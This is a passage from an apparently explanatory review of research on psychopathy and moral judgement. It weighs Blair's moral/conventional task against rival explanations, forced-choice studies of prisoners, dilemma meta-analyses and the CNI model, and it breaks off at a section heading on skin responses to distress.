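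Blair's reply, that these detained men wanted to appear reformed, may well be true, but then their answers can't be taken as a record of what they thought. To keep the original conclusion, Blair has to suppose that the men were both insincere and unable to tell the two kinds of rule apart. There is some reason to think they were both. A man who wanted to seem decent and knew how decent people answer would presumably answer as they do, while a man who couldn't tell which rules still apply when a teacher permits breaking them might play safe and defend them all. But a man who knew the difference could also play safe, especially if he thought the staff valued obedience above everything. Since both men might give strict answers, such answers are weak evidence that the men lacked the distinction.

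Impression management, the attempt to control how one appears to others, could even be the whole explanation. On this view, the men understood the distinction but hid that they did. The difference should then disappear when the answers have no consequences, or when condemning everything no longer makes a good impression. It should also be largest in people who score high on the interpersonal items, such as lying and manipulation, whereas Blair's theory predicts that it should be largest in those who score high on the affective items.

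The wish to be released cannot by itself explain the difference between the groups in Blair's first study, because the comparison patients were also in hospital and presumably wanted to leave too. High scorers would have to be more inclined to act on that wish, which is plausible given how the checklist selects them. Impression management is a poorer explanation of the results for children, who had no release to hope for, and for the adolescents in Dolan and Fullam's study, whose high scorers were unusually lenient.

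### Attention and practical reason

In the psychologist Joseph Newman's theory, called response modulation, high scorers have emotional responses but fail to notice emotional information when they are busy with something else. *Fearful Faces do Not Lead to Faster Attentional Deployment* summarises the theory's main implication, which is that emotional deficits should come and go with the situation and with what the person is trying to do.

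Some evidence fits this. In *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, people with high psychopathy scores produced a wide variety of emotional responses when asked to try. The researchers accept that such people do not respond normally in daily life, but distinguish this from being unable to respond. If high scorers can respond but usually do not, the second step of the argument needs rewording, because they do not lack emotional responses in the way a colour-blind person lacks colour vision.

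In the interview, the question about permission draws attention to the teacher and leaves the victim out. Someone with a narrow focus might consider only the permission and answer like Carl. If so, a reminder, such as asking beforehand how the other child would feel, should restore the usual answer. Blair's theory predicts a reminder would help much less.

A narrow focus could also produce Ben's answers. The respondent has already said that talking in class is not OK when the interviewer asks him to suppose that it is permitted. If he stays fixed on his first judgement and barely takes in the supposition, he will say "not OK" again, for conventional and moral acts alike. This is speculative, but adults with high scores have trouble changing a response after it stops being rewarded. Blair notes that the evidence for this is less clear in children. Researchers could easily test this explanation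 by asking about permission first, or by having respondents repeat the supposition before they answer.

The philosophers Jeanette Kennett and Heidi Maibom have proposed a related explanation. Jurjako, Malatesti and McMillan (2018) describe both as defenders of rationalism, the view that moral understanding depends on reason more than on feeling. Maibom argues that people with high psychopathy scores are bad at practical reasoning, or reasoning about what to do. Kennett argues that they don't take reasons seriously, including reasons that concern their own future. The lifestyle items on the checklist, such as impulsivity and a lack of realistic long-term goals, lend this some support. If either philosopher is right, high scorers should also do badly on questions that involve no victim, such as whether a footballer could pick up the ball if the referee allowed it, or whether it makes sense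 to spend next month's rent.

Blair objects that high scorers struggle with planning and self-control only in tasks that have an emotional component. Blair also argues that autistic children pass the moral/conventional task despite pronounced difficulties with planning and self-control. This is good evidence against the idea that children work out the distinction by abstract reasoning alone. It is weaker evidence against Kennett, because a person can reason well in a laboratory and still disregard the reasons that apply to their own life.

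### Ability and development

The question about permission is hypothetical, and some people find such questions hard. Offenders often have below-average verbal ability and little schooling, so a group of them could show a weak distinction only because they misunderstood more of the test. According to Levy, intelligence accounted for more than half of the variation in performance in one study of offenders.

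Confusion, however, should produce errors in both directions. Suppose a respondent understands half of the permission questions and guesses on the others. On average he will say "still not OK" to three of the four moral stories and one of the four conventional ones, while Anna, the typical respondent, says it to all four moral stories and none of the conventional ones. The difference between the two kinds of story falls from 4 to 2. Blair's patients erred mainly towards strictness, which does not look like guessing.

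Delayed development is a variant of this explanation. *The Association Between Callous–Unemotional Traits, Externalizing Problems, and Gender* cites a meta-analysis in which juvenile delinquents had reached a lower stage of moral development than other adolescents, with a larger gap among those with callous-unemotional traits. But tests of moral stage mostly measure how people justify their judgements. Ordinary preschoolers give very simple justifications and still draw the moral/conventional distinction, so a delay would have to be extreme to remove it. A delay also predicts that the difference between groups shrinks with age, which researchers could check by testing the same children again several years later.

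### Knowing without caring

The remaining possibility is that high scorers know which acts are wrong, and why, but give this little weight when they decide what to do. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013) reports a result of this kind from 102 students who were given dilemmas. Students with more psychopathic traits, particularly affective ones, were more likely to say they would harm someone for a greater good, but no more likely to call it acceptable. The students rated their own traits, and presumably few would have scored high on the PCL-R, so the result may not carry over to offenders.

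"Knowing what is wrong" can also mean either believing that an act such as hitting is wrong or knowing only that other people think so. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) describes a study in which researchers asked some participants whether they found an act acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggested that psychopathy is associated with differences in both judgments. Levy expects the difference to be mainly in people's own views. He predicts that high scorers would deny that some moral rules bind them if researchers asked the right questions and removed the incentive to look good. This would mean that high scorers lack some of the usual moral beliefs, rather than holding them and ignoring them.

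### Comparing the predictions

The table lists what each explanation predicts for four kinds of evidence. "Free ratings" are answers like those in the interview studies. In a forced-choice test, researchers tell participants in advance how many of the acts are moral wrongs, so they cannot call every act wrong. Some entries are inferences, because the theories' proponents did not always consider these tests.

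Blair predicts a weak bodily response to distress, but people who know that hitting is wrong and don't care would likely show one too. A forced-choice test separates these two explanations better, since only Blair's original theory predicts that people will sort moral and conventional violations poorly. More than one explanation could also be true, either of the same people or of different people. *Emotional Processing in Incarcerated Men and Women* (2026) notes that emotional problems in psychopathy may involve several processes rather than a single deficit. If so, a group average could mix several of these patterns.

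| Explanation | Free ratings | Forced choice | Stated reasons | Bodily response to distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learned aversion to harm (Blair) | Too lenient about moral acts when the teacher allows them | Poor sorting | Few mentions of the victim | Weak |
| Weaker aversion (Larsen) | Usual order, milder condemnation | Normal sorting | Victim mentioned, perhaps less often | Weak |
| Impression management | Too strict when something depends on the answers | Normal sorting | Whatever seems likely to impress | No difference expected |
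| Narrow attention (Newman) | Unusual, but normal after a reminder of the victim | Normal if the task directs attention to the victim | Few mentions of the victim without a prompt | Weak only when attention is elsewhere |
| Poor practical reason (Maibom, Kennett) | Unusual for non-moral rules as well | Poor if sorting requires careful reasoning | Inconsistent | No clear prediction |
| Low ability or delay | Errors in both directions, fewer with age or ability | Poor in proportion to ability | Simple or confused | No difference expected |
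| Knowledge without concern | Normal if honest | Normal sorting | Victim mentioned as usual | Weak |

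## Forced-choice studies: separating understanding from answering strategy

Several of these explanations predict similar free ratings but different sorting results, so a sorting test can help to choose between them. In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl report such a test with 109 prisoners, who judged 16 acts knowing that half were moral wrongs. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did.

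### What free ratings mix together

Suppose Ben, the invented respondent who condemns everything, judges eight moral and eight conventional acts and says that each would be wrong whatever any authority said. He gets all eight moral acts right and all eight conventional acts wrong. He would get this score if he saw no difference between the two kinds of act, but also if he saw the difference and had decided to condemn everything.

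Psychologists who study perception distinguish sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell two kinds of thing apart, from response bias, which is how readily they give one answer rather than the other. An airport screener who opens nearly every bag will find almost all the knives but will also open many bags that contain none. A screener who opens few bags will miss some knives, but may be just as good at reading an X-ray.

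In the usual model, each act gives the respondent an impression of how far its wrongness depends on authority. Moral acts give a stronger impression of independence on average, but the impressions vary and the two kinds overlap. The respondent says "still wrong" whenever the impression is stronger than some cut-off. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

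sensitivity = z(share of moral acts called "still wrong") − z(share of conventional acts called "still wrong")

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. The first three respondents in the table have the same sensitivity and differ only in where they put the cut-off. (The figures are invented.)

| Respondent | Moral acts "still wrong" | Conventional acts "still wrong" | Gap (percentage points) | Sensitivity |
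|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 84% | 16% | 68 | 2 |
| Strict | 99% | 69% | 30 | 2 |
| Lenient | 31% | 1% | 30 | 2 |
| Condemns everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | unknown |

The gap alone wrongly makes the strict and lenient respondents look less than half as good at telling the acts apart. The formula corrects this error, but it doesn't help with the last row, because someone who gives the same answer every time reveals nothing about what they can distinguish. With only four stories of each kind, as in the school interview, many respondents will give the same answer to a whole set.

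High scorers also don't always favour the same kind of answer. Blair's patients were strict, but in a brain-imaging study by Fede and colleagues (2016), described in the Psychonomic Society's *We need to talk about Kevin (and psychopathy)*, high scorers chose "not wrong" more often than others when participants were free to call each item wrong or not wrong. They may have been worse at recognising wrongs or just less willing to condemn them, and we can't tell which from the answers alone.

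### What sorting changes

A forced-choice test fixes the cut-off in advance. If respondents must put exactly eight of the 16 acts in the moral group, none can be stricter or more lenient than the others, and they differ only in how well they choose. Ben may want to condemn all 16, but he has to decide which eight to leave out. If he ignores the instruction and calls everything moral, he scores 8 out of 16, which is what he would average by guessing. The strict, lenient and balanced respondents in the table would all average between 13 and 14 on this test.

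Scores on such a test are always even numbers, because each conventional act placed in the moral group means a moral act is misplaced too. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight acts from 16. One is completely right, and 64 contain a single swap, which gives a score of 14. Someone who guesses therefore scores 14 or more about once in 200 attempts, so even one person's score can be good evidence that they were not guessing.

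The drawback is that sorting requires less of respondents than free judgement does. Someone who finds hitting only very slightly more wrong than talking in class can still put every act in the correct group. Levy adds that knowing half the acts are moral violations also helps, because respondents then don't have to work out where morality ends. Respondents could also sort by something other than authority independence, such as whether an act is a crime. Hitting people and taking their things are crimes, while talking in class is not, and prisoners have had more opportunity than most people to learn the difference.

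A high score is therefore weaker evidence of ordinary moral judgement than a low score would be of a deficit. If people failed even with this help, that would strongly support Blair's original theory.

### What the prisoners did

Aharoni and colleagues compared offenders with widely varying degrees of psychopathy to healthy people outside prison. According to Levy, they gave participants the list of acts and told them that half would be wrong even without a rule against them. They chose this format to reduce strategic answering.

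The total psychopathy score did not predict performance, but some of its facets did, as did other characteristics, including IQ. Levy reports that people with higher scores on the affective facet did worse.

The result for total scores is evidence against the first step of the four-step argument. If high scorers could not tell moral wrongs from conventional ones, removing the reward for strictness should not have helped them. The result fits impression management, weaker aversion and knowledge without concern, but it does not distinguish between them because all three predicted normal sorting.

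The result for the affective facet suggests the opposite. Blair's theory is about blunted feeling, so this is the facet that ought to matter, and the total score could easily hide its effect. Suppose that a one-standard-deviation rise in affective scores lowers performance by a quarter of a standard deviation, that the other three facets have no effect, and that all four correlate with each other at 0.5. If the facets vary equally, the total score would correlate with performance at only about −0.20. A study of 109 people would fail to detect a correlation of that size nearly half the time.

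But testing four facets raises the risk of a false positive. If none of them had a real effect, at least one would still pass the usual 5% significance test up to 19% of the time. The association deserves a second study designed to look for it. Until then, it is modest evidence for Blair's view.

Intelligence seems to have mattered more. According to Levy, it explained 54% of the variation in performance in this study. For intelligence alone, that would mean a correlation of about 0.73, which is remarkably high for a 16-item test, so the figure may cover several predictors together. Even a much weaker association would mean that scores varied enough for something to predict them, so the null result for psychopathy can't be simply because everyone got nearly everything right. It would also support the explanation that poor performance reflects low ability, at least for some offenders.

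### How much the null result rules out

A failure to find a correlation is only as informative as the study's chance of finding one. With 109 participants and the usual test of significance, the chances are roughly these:

| True correlation between total score and performance | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% |
| 0.2 | 55% |
| 0.3 | 89% |
| 0.4 | 99% |

If the correlation in the sample had been exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.19 to 0.19. At either end of that interval, psychopathy scores would account for less than 4% of the variance in performance. The study is therefore good evidence against a large deficit that grows steadily with the total score, but it provides little evidence about a small one.

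A deficit might also appear only near the top of the scale. If the sample resembled Hare's male offenders, about 16 of the 109 would have scored 30 or more. If those 16 sorted one standard deviation worse than everyone else, and the score made no difference below 30, the correlation across the sample would be only about −0.22, and the study would fail to detect it nearly four times in ten. A defender of Blair could reasonably say that his claim was always about such people, but would then need a larger sample of them than Blair's ten.

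Aharoni and colleagues took account of this in their conclusion, writing that the data were insufficient to infer that psychopathic individuals cannot know what is morally wrong. Levy attributes a stronger claim to them, that psychopathic offenders have intact moral knowledge, and argues against it. The figures above support the weaker claim that they published.

The study also doesn't show that the change of format caused the difference in results. Levy writes that removing the incentive to seem law-abiding eliminated the effect of psychopathy. That would follow if the same prisoners, or a random half of them, had shown the effect in free ratings. But Blair found the effect in patients at an English hospital, and the prisoners who didn't show it were a different group answering different questions. Perhaps these prisoners would have answered normally in Blair's interview too.

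### Whose view of morality the test measures

Levy's main objection is that the new format used by Aharoni and colleagues in effect asked whether normal people would think an act wrong without a rule, whereas Blair asked people what they themselves thought. An anthropologist can learn which acts a community regards as sinful, and classify new ones correctly, without believing that any of them is a sin. Prisoners with high psychopathy scores might likewise have learned how other people use the word "wrong". Levy says that sorting acts correctly does not amount to moral knowledge, since nobody can know something they do not believe.

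He also explains how someone could learn the pattern without feeling anything for victims. Whether a word applies usually depends on facts that no authority can change by announcement. A smashed window is still smashed if a headteacher declares it intact, and hitting still hurts if the headteacher permits it. A person can therefore notice that other people judge hitting by the pain it causes, whether or not it is permitted, just as they judge whether a window is broken by the state of the glass.

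On Levy's view, intelligent participants learn the pattern from how others talk. Those who can't must rely on their own reactions, and they make errors if those reactions are blunted. This would explain the associations with intelligence and the affective facet. It also implies that affective scores should predict errors mainly among participants with lower IQs, a test Levy does not mention. If they predicted errors equally well among the most intelligent prisoners, that would count against his explanation.

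The objection is good against anyone who treats correct sorting as proof of ordinary moral understanding. It is weaker against the cautious conclusion that Aharoni and colleagues published. They needed only to show that the evidence for an inability was inadequate, and people who can predict which acts others will call wrong even without a rule against them have at least one relevant ability. The objection also doesn't restore the first step of the four-step argument, because it gives a reason to distrust success in the sorting test but no new reason to think that people with high psychopathy scores would fail a better one.

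It does matter for the third step, the claim that high scorers lack the moral concept. Someone who sorts correctly by predicting other people's answers may be using moral words only in what philosophers call an "inverted commas" sense, so that "wrong" means "what people call wrong". But few people have ever seen a list of acts that would be wrong without a rule, so respondents have to work out those answers from something. If they rely on whether the act hurts someone, they are using the same consideration that ordinary children use, whatever they feel about it.

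When a test uses familiar acts, it is hard to tell whether people understand why an act is wrong or have only memorised that it is. Tests for colour-blindness use unfamiliar dot patterns for the same reason, since anyone can memorise the colour of a tomato. A moral sorting test could likewise use unfamiliar acts, like the made-up "dool" in Smetana's experiment with children. Respondents would learn what each act does to people and which rules forbid it, then pick out the moral wrongs. People who scored well on familiar acts only by memorising other people's verdicts should do badly. Those who understood what the verdicts depend on should do well, though they might still not care whether an act is wrong.

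Researchers could also ask half the participants for their own view and the other half for society's, as in the study of moral dilemmas described in *Beyond Trolleyology*. If people with more psychopathic traits gave unusual answers only because they misunderstood what society condemns, the link between traits and answers should be equally strong in both groups. The study found evidence of differences in both kinds of judgement, which is a small problem for Levy, who supposes that high scorers have learned society's pattern of judgements well. But dilemmas divide ordinary people too, so society's view of them is harder to predict than its view of hitting.

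### Later studies

Research on young offenders gives some support to the idea that people can recognise moral wrongs and still take them less seriously. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Sharlene Fernandes and Aharoni describe research in which juvenile offenders with psychopathic traits correctly distinguished moral violations from breaches of social rules, but rated the moral violations as less serious than other adolescents did. Fernandes and Aharoni infer that such offenders are not "morally blind" but lack a full understanding of moral situations.

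The second part of that inference is doubtful. The comparison group had neither criminal records nor psychopathic traits, so either factor could explain the difference in seriousness ratings. A boy who has grown up around serious violence might rate a punch as minor because he is comparing it with worse things. Low ratings could also come from a lenient response bias.

Fernandes and Aharoni's own research avoids the first of these problems because everyone in it was in custody. The participants, all adolescents, rated the importance of five values: care for others, fairness, loyalty, respect for authority and sanctity. Those who were callous and unemotional rated all five as less important than the others did. This fits Levy's expectation that high scorers will reject some moral demands when asked for their own opinion. It less obviously reflects a deficit in responding to suffering, since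 disloyalty and disrespect for authority need not have a victim.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl published another study of offenders' moral understanding in 2014, but no independent group appears to have repeated the 2012 sorting test with adult prisoners. The most useful replication would randomly assign prisoners to free ratings or forced sorting, use the same acts in both, and include enough people with high affective scores to test that facet separately. If prisoners with high psychopathy scores gave unusual answers only in the free ratings, that would be strong evidence of a strategy or a difference in strictness. If prisoners with high affective scores also sorted badly, after controlling for IQ, Blair's explanation would have much better support.

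## Other tests of moral judgement and the pooled results

Distinguishing hitting from talking in class is a small part of moral judgement. People also weigh one harm against another, give reasons, and decide how much to blame someone for an accident. If high scorers lacked the moral concept, as the third step of the four-step argument says, they should go wrong on some of these tasks too, and probably badly. On the whole they don't. They condemn clear wrongs much as other people do, though they seem to give somewhat less weight to harm and moral rules.

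### The 2016 meta-analysis

Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. The studies used two kinds of task.

In sacrificial dilemmas, participants decide whether to harm one person to save several. In the best-known ones, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, pulling a switch would divert the trolley to a track where it would kill one person. In another, pushing a heavy man off a footbridge would stop the trolley but kill him. Psychologists call it utilitarian to accept the sacrifice for the better outcome, and deontological to refuse because of a duty, such as the duty not to kill.

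The other tasks are based on Kohlberg's theory and test the reasons behind people's moral judgements. For example, participants read about Heinz, who can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug, and rank the considerations that bear on what he should do. Worrying about prison counts as a low level of reasoning and appealing to human rights as a high one.

People with higher psychopathy scores gave more utilitarian answers (a weighted correlation of .16) and reasoned at a lower level (.10). Squaring these correlations shows that psychopathy accounts for about 2.6% of the variance in utilitarian answers and 1% in level of reasoning. Of two participants picked at random, the one with the higher psychopathy score would give the more utilitarian answers about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The result for reasoning was not statistically significant (p = .11), although the paper's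 abstract says it was.

Marshall and colleagues did not include studies of the moral/conventional task, so their figures neither support nor undermine the first step of the argument. They also provide little evidence about people with high PCL-R scores. Researchers had used the PCL-R in only two of the dilemma samples, one of 32 men and one of 48, and the correlations were .02 and .33. Most of the other participants were students or members of the public who rated their own traits. Few of them would have very high scores, so a large deficit among those few could easily go unnoticed. The average could also be too high, since it was .18 in published studies and only .03 in unpublished ones.

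The scoring is also a problem, because Marshall and colleagues followed the usual practice of counting utilitarian answers as atypical. When Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, put such dilemmas to 672 Dutch people online, participants accepted about 75% of the sacrifices that needed no physical contact, like pulling the switch, and 37% of those that did, like pushing the man. Utilitarian answers are therefore unusual only in dilemmas that involve physical contact, and for those the pooled correlation with psychopathy was just .06.

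Marshall and colleagues analysed a third kind of test separately. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks people how much five concerns matter to them when they decide whether something is right or wrong. Someone who cares little about purity doesn't have a moral deficit for that reason alone, so it would have been misleading to add these results to the others. Six studies with 4,294 participants gave these averages:

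| Concern | Correlation with psychopathy |
|---|---|
| Harm | −.26 |
| Fairness | −.17 |
| Purity | −.15 |
| Authority | −.14 |
| Loyalty | −.07 (not significant) |

The correlation for harm corresponds to about 7% of the variance, a modest share but clearly more than in the main analysis. Marshall and colleagues say it was not significantly larger than the others. However, its 95% confidence interval (−.31 to −.21) does not overlap with those for purity (−.19 to −.10) and loyalty (−.15 to .02), so harm probably stands out from at least those two. This is roughly what Blair's theory predicts. The result is less impressive than it looks, though, because both measures are mostly questionnaires. Someone who admits on one form to not caring about other people's feelings will tend to say on the next that suffering matters less.

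### Self-interest and principle

A follow-up, *An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment* (Marshall, Watts and colleagues, 2017), looked more closely at reasons by giving 191 students both Kohlberg-type and sacrificial dilemmas. Students who described themselves as more selfish, uncaring and manipulative gave less weight to abstract principles (r = −.29) and more to personal interest (r = .22). Adjusting for verbal intelligence made little difference, so low verbal ability is unlikely to explain these results. But a separate scale for coldheartedness, which is closer to the trait in Blair's theory, predicted neither kind of reasoning.

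Psychopathic traits had no consistent relationship with the students' utilitarian choices. This null result is weak evidence, because the students' answers to one dilemma poorly predicted their answers to another. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, the dilemmas with physical contact scored 0.43 and the others 0.34. With a measure this unreliable, the observed correlation would be expected to be at least a third smaller than the true one. The meta-analysis had already included these data as an unpublished study, so the two results are not independent.

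### Judging an act and choosing it

Cima and colleagues gave 21 sacrificial dilemmas to 14 offenders with PCL-R scores of 26 or more, 23 other offenders and 35 men without convictions. All three groups accepted more of the sacrifices that needed no physical contact than of those that did, and overall the groups did not differ significantly. In a separate stress test, the stress hormone cortisol rose in the two comparison groups but not significantly in the high scorers. They concluded that people can make normal moral judgements without normal emotional responses, and that high scorers know right from wrong but don't care. The paper's title states this second conclusion and has become a popular summary of psychopathy.

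The groups were so small that the study had only about a 30% chance of detecting a true difference of half a standard deviation between the high scorers and the other offenders. A bigger problem is that the question, given in the methods section as "Would you X?", asks what the men would do. A man who knew that pushing someone off a bridge was wrong and didn't care might well say that he would do it. Normal answers are therefore odd evidence that the high scorers knew right from wrong without caring. They fit at least as well with the simpler idea that the high scorers knew and cared roughly as much as the other men, at least when the situation was imaginary.

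Tassy and colleagues found in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* that psychopathic traits predicted whether students would sacrifice someone to save others, but not whether they called the sacrifice acceptable. In one dilemma, deadly fumes are spreading towards 53 hospital patients, and the ventilation system could divert them to a room where one patient is asleep. Students who scored ten points higher on interpersonal and affective traits, a difference of nearly two standard deviations in this sample, had about 50% higher odds of choosing such a sacrifice.

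Tassy and colleagues found a significant effect of the traits on choice but not on judgement. This does not show that the traits affect choice more, because one result can be significant and the other not even when the true effects are the same, and Tassy and colleagues did not report a direct comparison. They suggest that earlier studies disagreed because their questions were worded differently, and they describe Cima's study as one that asked about judgement. Cima reports that it asked about choice, which makes it a counterexample to their explanation.

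### Accidents

In most moral tests the wrongs are deliberate, and people can condemn them just because the agent meant harm. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012), in *Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents*, separated the agent's intention from the outcome. In one story, Grace puts white powder from a container marked "sugar" in a friend's coffee. The powder is poison, and the friend dies. In another version, the container is marked "toxic" and Grace believes the label, but the powder is sugar and the friend is fine.

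Prisoners rated 48 such stories from 1 (morally forbidden) to 7 (morally acceptable). Twenty of the prisoners had PCL-R scores of 30 or more, and 25 had scores of 20 or less.

| Average rating | Low scorers | High scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Intended harm that happens | 1.40 | 1.37 |
| Intended harm that fails | 2.41 | 2.40 |
| Accidental harm | 3.84 | 4.63 |
| No harm, none intended | 6.02 | 6.17 |

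The groups differed only in their judgements of accidental harm, which people with high psychopathy scores found more acceptable. Young and colleagues think most people can't help blaming Grace a little because her friend died, even though it was an accident, and that high scorers feel less inclined to blame her.

The other ratings make that explanation less convincing. If high scorers were generally less moved by what happens to victims, they should see less difference between a failed poisoning and a successful one. They saw about the same difference as the low scorers (1.03 points against 1.01), though both groups rated intended harm so near the bottom of the scale that a real difference between the groups could have been hidden. When Young and colleagues added prisoners with intermediate scores, the affective facet was also nearly unrelated to ratings of accidents (r = .08). The interpersonal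 facet had a stronger correlation (r = .24), but neither correlation was significant.

Young and colleagues also consider an explanation based on attention, close to the theory of their co-author Joseph Newman. High scorers may focus on Grace's innocent intention and neglect an outcome that conflicts with it. Whichever explanation is right, these answers hardly suggest that high scorers lack a moral concept. Many people would decide on reflection that Grace did nothing wrong, and the high scorers came closer to saying so.

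### Causing fear

In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, Cardinale and Marsh tested the prediction that high scorers' judgements differ from other people's more about causing distress than about causing injury. They ran three studies, with 40, 39 and 51 participants recruited from their university and the surrounding area. In the first, participants rated how acceptable it would be to make remarks such as "You better watch your back". Those with more psychopathic traits found frightening remarks more acceptable (r = .35).

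The other two studies used stories in which the same act had different effects. In one, a stranger in a park laughs at you and you throw a rock. It either hits him on the head or just misses, and he either sees it coming or doesn't. Participants with psychopathy scores in the lower half of the sample thought it worse to frighten him with a near miss than to miss without his noticing. Those in the upper half did not judge these two cases significantly differently, but they did condemn hitting him. They were also no worse than the lower half at judging how frightened he would be.

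This is close to what Blair's theory predicts. High scorers recognise fear but apparently give it little moral weight when nobody gets hurt. The evidence is fragile, however. When Cardinale and Marsh used participants' actual scores and allowed for a general tendency to be lenient, psychopathy did not significantly predict judgements about causing fear. A difference appeared only when they split the sample in half and compared the two groups, and in the third study it narrowly missed significance (p = .052). They argue that high scorers may reason differently, so the effect need not grow steadily with the score. That could be true of people with extreme scores, but there is no obvious reason for the change to come at the midpoint of a largely student sample.

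### Traits with opposite effects

A total psychopathy score can also hide effects that run in opposite directions. Suppose that interpersonal traits make people more utilitarian and affective traits make them less so, by the same amount:

utilitarian answers = 0.5 × interpersonal − 0.5 × affective

If the two traits vary equally, the sum of the two scores will not correlate with the answers, however strong the separate effects are.

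*Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021) reports a similar pattern in 100 offenders. In one condition, the men saw pictures of people in distress after the dilemmas but did not have to reason about them. In that condition, men with higher affective scores made fewer utilitarian judgements (standardised coefficient −0.54) and choices (−0.45). Other facets had the opposite effect, and the effects cancelled out in the total score.

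The direction is surprising, because the usual view is that blunted feeling makes it easier to sacrifice someone. The coefficients compare men who differ in affective traits but have similar scores on the other facets that the analysis retained. Since the facets overlap considerably, such comparisons can exaggerate a facet's effect or even reverse it. The studies that Marshall and colleagues pooled include one similar result, from an unpublished study of 29 violent offenders. Those with higher affective scores appealed to advanced moral reasons more often, while those with higher scores on the other three facets did so less often. Neither study is strong enough to show that callous people are more principled, but together they are a good reason not to treat a null result for total scores, such as the one from the forced-choice study of prisoners, as conclusive.

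### Separating rules from consequences

Someone who would push the man off the footbridge may care a great deal about the five people on the track, care little about the rule against killing, or prefer doing something to doing nothing. Gawronski and Ng explain in *Beyond Trolleyology* that answers to an ordinary sacrificial dilemma don't show which of these is the reason. Their alternative, the CNI model, uses four versions of each dilemma. In one example, you run a hospital where a student volunteer has caught a contagious virus. In two versions, you decide whether to give the student a medicine that stops the virus spreading but will kill her. In the other two, you decide whether to send her home for treatment that will save her life, at the risk of spreading the virus. In each pair, the virus is deadly to vulnerable people in one version and causes only stomach cramps in the other.

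The model assumes that a person decides by the consequences with probability C. If not, they follow the moral norm with probability N, and if they do neither, they choose inaction with probability I. When acting breaks a norm but has better consequences, as on the footbridge, the chance that they act is:

C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

The table shows what the model predicts for three invented people, all with I = 0.5.

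| Chance of acting | Typical (C = .20, N = .70) | More concerned with outcomes (C = .44, N = .70) | Less concerned with norms (C = .20, N = .20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill her to stop a deadly virus | 32% | 52% | 52% |
| Kill her to stop a mild virus | 12% | 8% | 32% |
| Save her and risk spreading a mild virus | 88% | 92% | 68% |
| Save her and risk spreading a deadly virus | 68% | 48% | 48% |

The last two people look the same in the first row, which shows the only kind of dilemma most earlier studies used. They differ in the second and third rows, where the person less concerned with norms is more willing to kill for a trivial benefit and less willing to save a life at a trivial risk.

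*Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment* reports a preregistered study of 443 participants. People higher in psychopathy were less sensitive to moral norms, and this was linked specifically to the interpersonal and affective facets of psychopathy. Psychopathy had no reliable relationship with sensitivity to consequences. A later study, described in PsyPost's *New scientific findings provide a deeper understanding of how psychopathic traits influence moral decisions*, also found weaker sensitivity to norms, and it linked most psychopathic traits to a greater readiness to act.

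A weak response to norms could mean that people don't know the norms or that they give them little weight. *Psychopathy and Moral Dilemma Judgments* found that personal and societal standards both contributed to the link with psychopathy, though in different ways for consequences, norms and the general preference for action. High scorers may therefore have unusual views of their own and also be somewhat mistaken about what others think. Or they may overestimate how similar other people are to them, in which case their view of society would partly reflect their own standards.

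### The 2020 review and a reply

In *Are Psychopathy Checklist (PCL) psychopaths dangerous, untreatable, and without conscience?*, Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths (2020) reviewed the research on people assessed with Hare's checklists and found "no consistent, well-replicated evidence" of observable deficits in moral judgement. The team that ran the study of 443 participants replied that the review had considered only traditional dilemmas, and that their own results showed substantial differences in how far people conform to moral norms.

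The objection is fair, since a test that mixes three influences can easily miss a change in one of them. But the review was about people with high checklist scores. Gawronski and Ng's list of groups tested with the CNI model includes students, military cadets and online workers but no prisoners. The reply therefore shows that people in the general population with more psychopathic traits respond less to moral norms, and it does little to weaken the review's conclusion about offenders.

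### Which deficit remains

Psychopathy seems unlikely to involve a general failure to recognise moral wrongs. In Young's study, prisoners with PCL-R scores of at least 30 condemned deliberate harm as severely as other prisoners did. The evidence that people high in psychopathy give worse reasons for their moral judgements is weak, and it points more to a preference for self-interest than to an inability to follow a moral argument. The most consistent finding is that they give less weight to harm and moral norms, but it comes mainly from studies of people outside prison.

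High scorers behave worse than other people, but this is partly true by definition, because juvenile delinquency and varied crimes raise a person's PCL-R score. Behaviour that the checklist does not count would be better evidence. The journalist Eric Dolan reports in *Psychopathic individuals recognize unfairness but are less likely to punish it* (2025) that people with more psychopathic traits were less willing to punish unfair behaviour, especially when they had to give something up to do so. The researchers attributed this more to self-interest than to a failure to notice the unfairness.

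If the deficit is mainly one of weight, the third step of the four-step argument is doubtful. A judge who gives unusually light sentences for theft still knows what theft is, and someone who gives little weight to another person's fear may still understand that frightening people counts against an act. Levy's objection to the sorting test, that high scorers may only have learned other people's verdicts, still applies to familiar wrongs such as poisoning a friend. A memorised list less easily explains normal ratings of failed poisonings and mislabelled sugar, because those ratings depend on working out what Grace believed.

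## Evidence on emotion, empathy and the brain

The second step of the four-step argument is that high scorers answer moral questions unusually because they lack the emotional response other people have to a victim's distress. This idea is older than the moral/conventional task. In *The Mask of Sanity*, first published in 1941, the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley wrote of the psychopath's relation to goodness, love and horror that "it is as though he were colorblind" (quoted in Larsen).

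High scorers probably respond somewhat less to other people's distress on average, but the difference seems to be small, most tests don't detect it, and it may depend on what the person is attending to. The evidence fits this claim better than it fits Cleckley's comparison with colour blindness. Colour-blind people can't see red by trying harder, so if the comparison is right, high scorers should respond weakly to suffering whatever they are doing and whatever a researcher asks of them.

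### Skin responses to distress

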